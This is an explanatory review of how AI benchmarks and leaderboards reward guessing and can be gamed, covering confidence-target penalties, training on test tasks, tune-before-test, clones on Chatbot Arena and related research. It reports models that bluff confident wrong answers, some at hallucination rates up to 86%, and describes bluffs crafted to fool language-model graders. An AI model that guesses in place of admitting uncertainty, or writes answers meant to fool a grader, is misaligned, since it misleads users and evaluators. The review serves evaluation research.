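- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

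p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence target. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above t. This is a form of cost-weighted error in which abstention is the safe choice. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

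Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Guessing on all 40 would add, on average, 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Scoring rule | Guess on the other 40 | Say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (t = 0) | 70 | 60 |
| t = 20%, penalty 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| t = 50%, penalty 1 | 40 | 60 |
| t = 75%, penalty 3 | −20 | 60 |

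A penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage all guessing. At a confidence target of 20%, a guess with a 25% chance of being right still raises the expected score, which is appropriate if the designer considers a wrong answer a minor nuisance.

Exams for people have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. On a question with five choices, a quarter-point penalty gives a blind guess an average score of zero, though a student who can rule out one choice still gains on average by guessing. C. K. Chow analyzed the trade-off in automatic classification between errors and cases a classifier declines to label in 1970.

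Earlier hallucination tests also penalized wrong answers, but usually didn't state the penalty in the question. A model therefore can't adjust how often it abstains to suit the penalty, and a model that abstains often will score best under some penalties while one that guesses often will score best under others. If the question states a confidence target, one model can score best at every target by adjusting its answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model for a probability.

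### Effects on real models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They began with two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

| Instructions | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
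| Scoring not mentioned | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| "Wrong answers cost nothing" | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| "Wrong answers cost nothing" | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The quoted instruction in the table is a paraphrase. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and had the higher accuracy. Its accuracy was lower in the first test because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge.

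They then tested whether a developer would gain by adding a safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and said "I don't know" if they disagreed. The researchers ran this test in February 2026 on four models that were leading at the time and have since had successors. Each cell shows the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

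| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Penalty of 1, not mentioned | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. The safeguard raised every model's score when the scoring included a penalty of 1.

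The middle column shows that the penalty produces this reversal even when the question doesn't mention it. Stating the penalty also helps, because models that know the rule can adjust to it. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 this way without any safeguard. Kalai and colleagues also report a small gain from the safeguard when the question says that wrong guesses aren't penalized, but they used a different procedure in that case, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

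The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher, but not whether developers would train their models differently if benchmarks changed. It covers only short questions with a single correct answer.

### Which benchmarks penalize wrong answers

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that were influential leaderboards or appeared on them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

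Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, also ranks models mainly by accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it in mid-2025, every reported score was below 30%, so on most questions, guessing instead of abstaining could raise a model's score but not lower it. The exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

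By 2026 some evaluations subtracted points for wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, also subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have replaced all three, but the rates show how much models can differ in their tendency to guess instead of abstaining.

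### Who chooses the target

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. As Kalai and colleagues note, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A benchmark's designer can't know what each user will do with the answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary or random confidence target gives a fair test if the question includes it. They suggest testing each model at several targets.

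Combining the results into one leaderboard score requires choosing how much each target counts. For a target t, subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer has the same effect on a single decision as giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, but the two methods produce different averages. At a target of 90%, changing a wrong answer to "I don't know" gains 9 points under the penalty and 0.9 under the partial credit. The highest targets can therefore dominate an average of scores that use the penalty.

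Averaging the credit version over all targets from 0 to 1 leads back to squared error. Suppose a model has an answer in mind and gives it whenever the target is below some level r. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is

(1 + y)/2 − (r − y)²/2.

The first term rewards knowing the answer. The second is half the squared error of r, so the model does best by setting r to its true chance of being right. A test with many stated targets therefore measures the model's true confidence, even though the model never reports a probability.

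A harder objection is that people rarely state a target when they ask a question, so a developer could train a model to abstain when it sees the benchmark's instructions and bluff otherwise. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated target are closer to real use. Penalizing errors on such questions would test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, but the benchmark's designer would have to decide how serious each mistake is.

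### Graders that accept bluffs

Many benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer is right, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. If the grader accepts a fraction e of wrong answers, a guess with probability p of being right earns the point with probability p + (1 − p)e. Guessing then pays whenever

p > (t − e)/(1 − e).

With a target threshold t of 75% and a grader that accepts one wrong answer in five, answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds about 69%. If a developer learns to write bluffs that the grader accepts three times in four, this effective threshold falls to zero and the penalty no longer deters guessing. A designer can raise t to compensate for a known grader error rate, but a developer can change that rate by making bluffs more convincing.

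The grader also has to recognize an abstention. "I would guess 1912" is neither a plain answer nor a refusal, and the scheme has no score for it. Longer answers are even harder to grade, since a biography may contain forty true statements and one false one.

### Models that misjudge their confidence

A penalty helps only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers but is right on only about half of them. At a target of 75%, it will answer and lose 1 point per question on average. In the experiment with four leading models, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

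This result is fair if errors do that much harm, since users would be better off without the answers. It also gives developers a reason to improve their models' judgment. But a negative score doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or only misjudges what it has, and buyers would learn little from a leaderboard topped by a program that never answers. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers alongside the score avoids these problems.

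### Comparing models that skip different questions

When a model can abstain, evaluators often report both its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. If accuracy alone decides the ranking, a developer can easily game it by having the model answer only the question it is surest of. Using both numbers often doesn't determine which model should rank higher. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 81 right, while another answers 50 and gets 48 right. The second model is more accurate, at 96% against 90%, but has lower coverage.

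Stating a penalty for wrong answers determines which model is better for a given user. If each wrong answer loses L points, the models score 81 − 9L and 48 − 2L, so the first is better if L is below about 4.7. That threshold corresponds to a confidence target of about 82%.

Sometimes the user also cares about the answers a model withheld. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes an image-recognition service whose free version declines some images and whose paid version labels them all. A customer choosing between two such services wants to know how well each would do if it couldn't abstain. The free version's accuracy is a poor guide, because a service can decline exactly the images it would get wrong.

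Choe and colleagues treat the withheld answers as missing data. They show that an evaluator can estimate the full score if the test cases are independent of the training data and the classifier has some chance of answering every kind of case. For example, if the classifier answers a type of difficult image one time in five, the evaluator can count each of those answers five times. Their method is a more efficient version of this idea.

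If a classifier always declines a certain type of image, we can't estimate how well it would have answered, because its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. The developer controls when the model declines, and a developer with something to hide has no reason to let it answer a random sample of difficult cases. Choe and colleagues suggest that, in safety-critical uses, a policy may have to require this.

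## Training a model for the benchmark

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to abstain, but it doesn't stop the developer from training on the test questions or on the test task, which means the type of question the benchmark asks.

### Why practice is hard to forbid

A model trained on a benchmark's test data may be able to recite it. A speaker in the AI Engineer talk series reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus, when given the first part of a problem from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, could produce the rest word for word. It could do the same with the answers.

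Such training can also happen by accident. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of French-English language models, reports that the filters developers use to select high-quality web text tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly. A developer who filters for quality may therefore raise the share of test questions in the training data.

Developers can train a model on the test task without copying the benchmark's questions, so a search for copied questions won't detect this training. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer might collect instructions that match a benchmark's format or tune a model with feedback that resembles the benchmark's grading, and the rules often don't exclude either. A ban would be hard to write, because practicing multiple-choice science questions is also a way of learning science. It would be even harder to enforce, because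 the leading companies keep their training data secret.

How much a model gains from training for a benchmark depends on the training data. Godey and colleagues first continued training their models on a mix with more instruction-style text, including the official training sets of some benchmarks, and scores didn't improve significantly. When they added the test sets, scores rose to competitive levels, even on benchmarks left out of the mix, but the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. Even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the mix, the models were only moderately better than comparable open ones.

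### A race between two developers

In Chen and colleagues' leaderboard game, each developer has a model of fixed latent quality and chooses how much effort to put into training it for the benchmark. This effort raises the score but not the quality. The developer's payoff is

payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the effort.

The reward might be publicity or new customers, and a better rank never earns less than a worse one.

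Suppose developer A's model scores 80 without special training and developer B's weaker model scores 79. Special training can add up to 10 points to either score, at $100,000 per point. First place is worth $1 million more than second, and A wins ties.

If neither trains for the benchmark, B can take first place for a little over $100,000. A can take it back for much less, and the two keep overtaking each other until A reaches 89 points at a cost of $900,000. B can't go any higher, so it stops training. But A is now wasting $900,000, because 80 points would be enough to beat a rival that doesn't train. Once A stops as well, B can again take first place for a little over $100,000.

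The example therefore has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues proved two general results about such games. The first is that any equilibrium would rank the models correctly, assuming that a stronger model needs less effort to reach a given score and that this advantage doesn't shrink at higher scores. If the extra effort needed to move a weaker model above a stronger one were worthwhile, the stronger model's developer could regain the higher rank with no more extra effort than that, so the outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium.

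The second result is that no developer trains for the benchmark in any equilibrium. When the models are ranked in the right order, the last developer gains nothing from effort, so it makes none. The next developer up can then stay ahead without effort, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top. This outcome is stable only if, for every model, the higher rank is worth no more than the effort needed to overtake the model above. If this condition fails for any adjacent pair, the game has no equilibrium.

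The condition often fails on real leaderboards. A developer can overtake a competitor with little effort when scores are close together, as they are on a benchmark so easy that all the leading models do well, or so hard that they all do badly. Large differences in reward between ranks add to the temptation to train for the benchmark. A winner-take-all reward concentrates competition at the top, while competition is weaker at every rank if rewards decline gradually.

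These theorems cover only developers who choose a fixed amount of effort. If A and B can choose at random, the example does have an equilibrium. Each developer makes no effort 10% of the time and otherwise trains up to a score picked uniformly at random between 80 and 89. Reaching 85, for instance, costs B $600,000 and wins the $1 million prize 60% of the time, so B breaks even on average. This equilibrium is not reassuring, because the two developers together spend an average of $900,000 to compete for the prize, and the weaker model comes first 49.5% of the time.

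### Giving every model the same practice

A designer who can't stop developers from training their models for the benchmark can give every model the same training. In a method called tune-before-test, the designer announces an amount of task-specific training, applies it to every submitted model, and then scores them. In the example, training both models until they gain the full 10 points brings them to 90 and 89, and no further training can put B ahead.

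The designer rarely has to go that far. Chen and colleagues proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium in definite choices, with no gaming and a correct ranking, under these conditions:

- With equal training, a better model gets a higher score.
- Each extra unit of training adds no more to the score than the one before, and the score approaches a ceiling.
- The extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.
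- Each extra unit of effort costs the developer at least as much as the one before.
- Ties don't favor the weaker model.
- After the designer's tuning, overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth.

The designer controls only the last condition. More tuning never makes overtaking easier, so if some amount of tuning removes the temptation, any larger amount will too.

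Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The benchmark was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its latent quality, trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples, and fitted curves to the scores.

Without tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. If every model were first tuned for 500 steps, the second-largest would need about 5,890 more steps to match the largest. After 3,000 steps of tuning, changing any model's position would take at least 384,668 more steps.

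The required effort rises so steeply because stronger models also learn faster. In one pair, the weaker model gained about a third as much as the stronger one from each doubling of training, on the scale of the fitted curves. The effort it needs to catch up grows roughly with the cube of the designer's tuning, so doubling the tuning multiplies that effort by about eight. If a higher rank were worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of tuning would stabilize this pair, though their formula leaves out a constant factor.

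The figure of 384,668 steps is an extrapolation, since no model in the experiment trained for more than 3,000. It relies on extending the curves to more than 100 times that length, and a small error in a model's estimated ceiling could change the figure greatly. The general pattern, that each additional step helps less, is more certain than the exact number.

### What tune-before-test takes for granted

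The designer has to be able to train the submitted models. This is simple if anyone can download their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A company that keeps its weights secret would have to give them to the designer or let the designer train the model through the company's own service, where the designer couldn't check what else happens to the model.

Tuning also costs money for every model and every benchmark, and the designer needs practice material that doesn't overlap with the test. For a benchmark of very difficult problems, writing enough practice problems could cost as much as writing the test.

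Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning makes it harder to separate what a model can do from how well it adapts. A buyer who plans to use the model without tuning it may care more about the untuned score. Developers might also respond by building models that learn unusually quickly from a little training. The game leaves out this possibility because it treats latent quality as fixed.

The game also assumes that scores are exact. As models approach the same ceiling, their scores get closer, and chance can reverse their order on a finite test even if nobody has trained for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues leave noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors to further work. According to them, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that tune-before-test made rankings more consistent across many benchmarks, so the method has some support that doesn't depend on the game.

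Assuming that each model has a single latent quality is a reasonable approximation, with exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models one capability number, based on its scores on some of 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, these numbers explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. But Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Chen and colleagues can treat quality as a weighted mix of abilities, but then the ranking is correct only for that benchmark's mix.

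In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study developers who invest in several abilities and want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In one example, there are two developers and two categories, and each developer is four times as productive as the other in a different category. In equilibrium, each invests only in its stronger category, winning two thirds of the comparisons there and losing two thirds in the other. An overall ranking would show a tie, even though the two models are very different.

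A stable outcome exists in this game if returns to investment diminish quickly enough. A slightly better model wins only slightly more comparisons, so a developer gets no sudden reward for barely overtaking a rival. This suggests that much of the instability in the leaderboard game comes from the jump in reward between one rank and the next. Raman and colleagues assume that all investment builds real ability, so their result doesn't show that head-to-head comparisons prevent gaming.

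### Prizes for contestants who can still improve their models

Customers and the press largely determine what a high leaderboard rank is worth, but the host of a contest sets the prizes. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) examines which prizes encourage useful work. In the paper, contestants can put in creative effort, such as finding a new way to represent the data, or mechanistic effort, such as trying standard settings until the score rises. Both improve the score, but only creative effort helps the host with future problems.

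Masaya Kawamata, who won a Kaggle contest on predicting heart disease, produced new features of the patients in two ways. Kawamata adapted a method for compressing data such as images, which Qiu and colleagues classify as creative, and used a standard program that tries out formulas automatically, which they classify as mechanistic.

Any sensible project includes some mechanistic work, so Qiu and colleagues compare how contestants work with how they would work if there were no prizes and they cared only about how a good score would help their careers. They say a contestant hacks the benchmark if the contest increases their mechanistic effort but not their creative effort.

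Suppose the first 10 hours of mechanistic work add 3 points an hour, the next 10 add 2, and any further hours add 1. An hour of creative work adds 2.5 points for a strong contestant, 1.5 for an average one and 0.5 for a weak one. Everyone works 10 hours if there are no prizes, 20 if prizes are modest and 30 if they are steep, and spends each hour on whichever kind of work adds more points.

| Contestant | No prizes | Modest prizes | Steep prizes |
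|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 mechanistic | 10 mechanistic, 10 creative | 10 mechanistic, 20 creative |
| Average | 10 mechanistic | 20 mechanistic | 20 mechanistic, 10 creative |
| Weak | 10 mechanistic | 20 mechanistic | 30 mechanistic |

Modest prizes lead average and weak contestants to hack the benchmark. Steep prizes lead the average contestant to do creative work, because the easy mechanistic gains have run out. Qiu and colleagues proved more generally that only the less able contestants hack, and that fewer of them do when each step up the ranking brings a larger increase in the prize.

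However, their definition may make steep prizes look better than they are. The average contestant in the table does twice as much mechanistic work for steep prizes as for none, yet doesn't count as hacking because creative work also increases. This may suit a host who wants new ideas, but it is less suitable for one who wants the ranking to reflect ability, since mechanistic effort still inflates the scores.

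The advice applies to a different situation from the leaderboard game, in which large differences in reward destroy the equilibrium. Contestants can improve their models as well as train for the test, which is all that developers in the leaderboard game can do. Chance also affects the contest scores, so a tiny improvement doesn't guarantee a higher rank, which lets Qiu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists. Steep rewards therefore make more sense for a contest that calls for new methods than for a leaderboard that compares finished models.

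AI tools make mechanistic work easier. In the model without prizes, this leads more people to do only mechanistic work, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that hosts will need steeper prizes to sustain creative work. They don't calculate how steep the prizes should be, or when the extra creative work would justify steeper prizes.

Qiu and colleagues report that data from Kaggle support their predictions, but they could not observe creative or mechanistic work directly. In one version of their analysis, they infer creative work from steadily rising scores and mechanistic work from erratic ones. In another, they classify the techniques in about 1,500 scripts that contestants published. Those scripts cover only 3% of the entries, and contestants who share their code may work differently from those who don't.

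### Tasks that developers can't predict

Tune-before-test reduces how much a developer gains by training a model for the benchmark, and random tasks make it hard to know what to train the model on. Truong and colleagues proved that if a fixed, published set of tasks leaves anything out, then for some combination of tasks that matter to society, the developer's best response to the benchmark will be worse for society than another model it could have built.

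In the simplest alternative, the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection and scores the model on it. The developer then does best by maximizing the model's average performance over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

A developer's uncertainty about which tests are in the collection can lead it to improve abilities that the evaluator cannot test. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the collection includes legal questions in Swahili, it has some reason to train for them, even if the evaluator has never thought of such a test. This incentive disappears if the developer learns what the collection contains.

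A score on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 100 tasks from a much larger collection has a typical error of 2 points. But each task that the evaluator reveals also tells developers something about the collection. Truong and colleagues consider a developer whose initial beliefs match what society needs, and who updates them after each round. If the evaluator reveals k tasks a round, the loss to society after t rounds is at most

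4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference that any two models could have on one task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, the bound is 0.36B after 10 rounds. After 34 rounds it is greater than B, so it no longer guarantees anything, because no model can fall short by more than B.

New questions of the same kinds don't solve this problem, because the developer has learned which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep adding new kinds of tasks as outside feedback reveals what the collection lacks. Evaluators could also combine the two remedies by drawing the tasks after developers submit their models and then tuning every model on those tasks.

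### How many tasks a developer must train on

Many benchmarks combine scores from dozens of tasks, and some ways of combining them are easier to exploit than others. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each task's dataset as a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on a dataset is then like bribing that voter to put the model first. They ask how many datasets a developer must train on to reach the top of the overall ranking.

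The comparison covers four rules for ranking models. The mean ranks models by their average score, and the median ranks them by their middle score. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model beats or ties with on a task, averaged over all tasks. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks.

The researchers calculated the answer for every model on two suites, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table gives the median number of tasks.

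| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An example with 24 tasks shows why the mean win rate is much harder to exploit. Suppose the leader's average score is 75% and another model scores 50% on every task, which puts it 600 percentage points behind in total. If training on a task raises the second model's score there to 100%, the model gains 50 points per task and draws level after 12 tasks.

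Now suppose the leader beats 95% of the field on every task and the second model beats 50%. Training on a task still gains the second model about 50 points, but it is 1,080 points behind, so it must train on 22 tasks to catch up. A perfect score on one task makes up little of the gap on the others, because the leader is already close to the maximum win rate on every task.

Most models in these medians are far from first place, but the developers most likely to train for the benchmark have models that are close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would put about 1% of the models in first place under either the mean or the median. The share is 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority, so the win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority for close contenders.

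Both rules have drawbacks. A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the ranking, so a developer could try to influence it by entering clones. Partly for this reason, the benchmark suite HELM used the mean score instead of the win rate for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although both suites had a clear winner.

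Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method always does it quickly. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both suites with standard software, and a developer could do the same.

They calculated their numbers by assuming that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and doesn't change scores on other tasks. Godey and colleagues' modest results with test sets suggest that real developers would gain less per task and would have to train on more tasks. A developer who trained only on the same type of task, without the test questions, would probably have to train on even more.

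### How common such training is

Evidence that models have memorized test questions does little to show whether they were trained on the test task, which is harder to observe. Ho and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of such training by counting a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight large AI developers had ever published a score on it. They took nine of these benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later, and estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. If developers train for the benchmarks they publicize, their models should look more capable on the first group.

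The models looked 0.12 units more capable on it. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so the difference equals roughly a fifth of a year's progress. When the researchers divided the benchmarks into groups at random, differences at least this large appeared about 22% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

An advantage worth a year or more of progress would probably have shown up, but the test could easily miss a smaller one because it covered only nineteen benchmarks. Publishing a score is also a poor sign of training for the benchmark, since developers may report scores on benchmarks they didn't prepare for and leave out some they did. Practice that also helps on similar benchmarks would raise both reported and unreported scores, reducing the difference between them.

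The test also averages over all models, so it could hide heavy training for benchmarks by a few developers. The ten most capable models in the data were within about 0.2 units of one another. An advantage of 0.12 units for only some of them could change which model ranks first, even if training for benchmarks has little effect on estimates of overall progress.

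## Submitting many models or many times

A developer can also reach first place by entering more often and hoping for a lucky score, without training for the benchmark. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model, the ranking has 14 entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%, while each rival's falls to about 7%.

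The best score also rises with the number of entries, even if they are all equally good. Suppose noise gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The better of two equally good entries then scores about 6 points above its true level on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of fifty about 22. As in winner-take-all forecasting contests, only the top result counts, so developers benefit from more variable scores even when the average stays the same. Tune-before-test doesn't fix this, because giving every model the same practice doesn't remove the noise.

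### Rankings from users' votes

On Chatbot Arena, now Arena, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Models face different opponents, so the platform can't simply compare their shares of wins. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

The platform finds the model strengths that make the observed votes most likely, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The leading models are much closer. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, which is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place.

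### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. The platform let some companies test model variants privately. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

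To measure the benefit of choosing which result to publish, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the company behind the platform, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores differed only by ordinary noise. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points either way. But a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

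The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a simulation with 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another it gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, and estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With scores spaced as they were in early 2026, even 11 points would move a model up nearly four places.

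LMArena also argues that testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits users. This is partly true, because the winning variant may be better as well as luckier. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two versions is more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference.

Even a real lead among voters may be weak evidence about the product that customers get. In April 2025 the platform criticized Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to please human voters. The platform's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), also announced stricter rules.

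Submitting more variants also gives a developer more user requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

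### The platform's present rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the platform ban the withdrawal of scores and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The platform chose a different remedy, which is to collect new votes after a model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, sets out the rules, and a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps them:

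- Any developer may test several variants in private, as far as capacity allows, and may withdraw an unreleased one.
- If the platform tested a model before its release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive.
- A developer who lists a model shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it isn't, the platform removes the model until it can test it again.

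Fresh votes reduce the inflation because a model's luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them. If the old votes still count, adding an equal number of fresh ones only halves the inflation. Ranking models on fresh votes alone, as Hays and colleagues recommend, removes any advantage that private testing gives through luck.

Neither version of the rules limits how many nearly identical models a developer may release publicly, and each one collects its own fresh votes.

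### Why clones pay

Hays and colleagues study this second case, in which every entry is public. Submitting a clone, meaning an identical or nearly identical copy of a model, gives the developer another chance to get a high score by luck. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which can shift the fitted scores in either direction.

The paper assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which favors the platform's method. Developers want first place on one or more leaderboards, such as the one for all models or the one for models with downloadable weights. Suppose one of a developer's models has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about, but there is also a real chance that none of them will. Hays and colleagues proved that submitting another copy of that model then raises the developer's expected reward, provided the leaderboard has enough models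 and enough votes for each pair.

The theorem requires many votes because the new-opponent effect fades as votes accumulate. More votes also reduce noise, but the theorem assumes that the race stays close enough for luck to decide it.

The researchers also ran simulations based on Arena's leaderboards of January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as true, generated new votes, and added up to five clones of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as Coding and Expert, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and among models with many close rivals. The best and worst models gained little.

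### You-Rank-We-Rank

A platform could try to detect clones, but it often can't inspect a company's model, and a developer can alter a copy slightly. The remedy that Hays and colleagues propose, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't need to know which models are clones:

1. Each developer submits its models together with a ranking of them, from best to worst.
2. Users vote, and the platform fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
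3. The platform lowers any model's score that is above the score of a model its developer ranked higher, until the two are equal.
4. The platform ranks all models by the corrected scores and breaks ties within a company by the company's own order.

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and noise makes each copy score either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. The developer enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely.

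| Fitted score of A | Fitted score of B | Best score, standard method | Best score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1210 | 1210 | 1210 | 1210 |
| 1210 | 1190 | 1210 | 1210 |
| 1190 | 1210 | 1210 | 1190 |
| 1190 | 1190 | 1190 | 1190 |
| Average | | 1205 | 1200 |

The methods differ only in the third row, where B is lucky and A is not. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, B can't score above A, so its 1210 becomes 1190. The developer's best score is always A's, just as if B had never entered. Against a rival with a score of 1205, a single copy wins half the time. Two copies win 75% of the time under the standard method, but half the time under You-Rank-We-Rank.

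The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar idea in peer review, where authors rank their own papers. When the review scores contradict an author's ranking, that scheme averages them instead of taking the lower one. In the third row, averaging would give both copies 1200 and raise the average best score to 1202.5, so the developer would still benefit from submitting the clone.

Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer loses almost nothing by dropping its extra copies, however it ranks its models. A small incentive to keep them remains because of the new-opponent effect. Their bound on this incentive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so halving the bound takes four times as many votes. In the simulations, clones gained nothing on average under this method, though a few models still rose by up to about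 two places.

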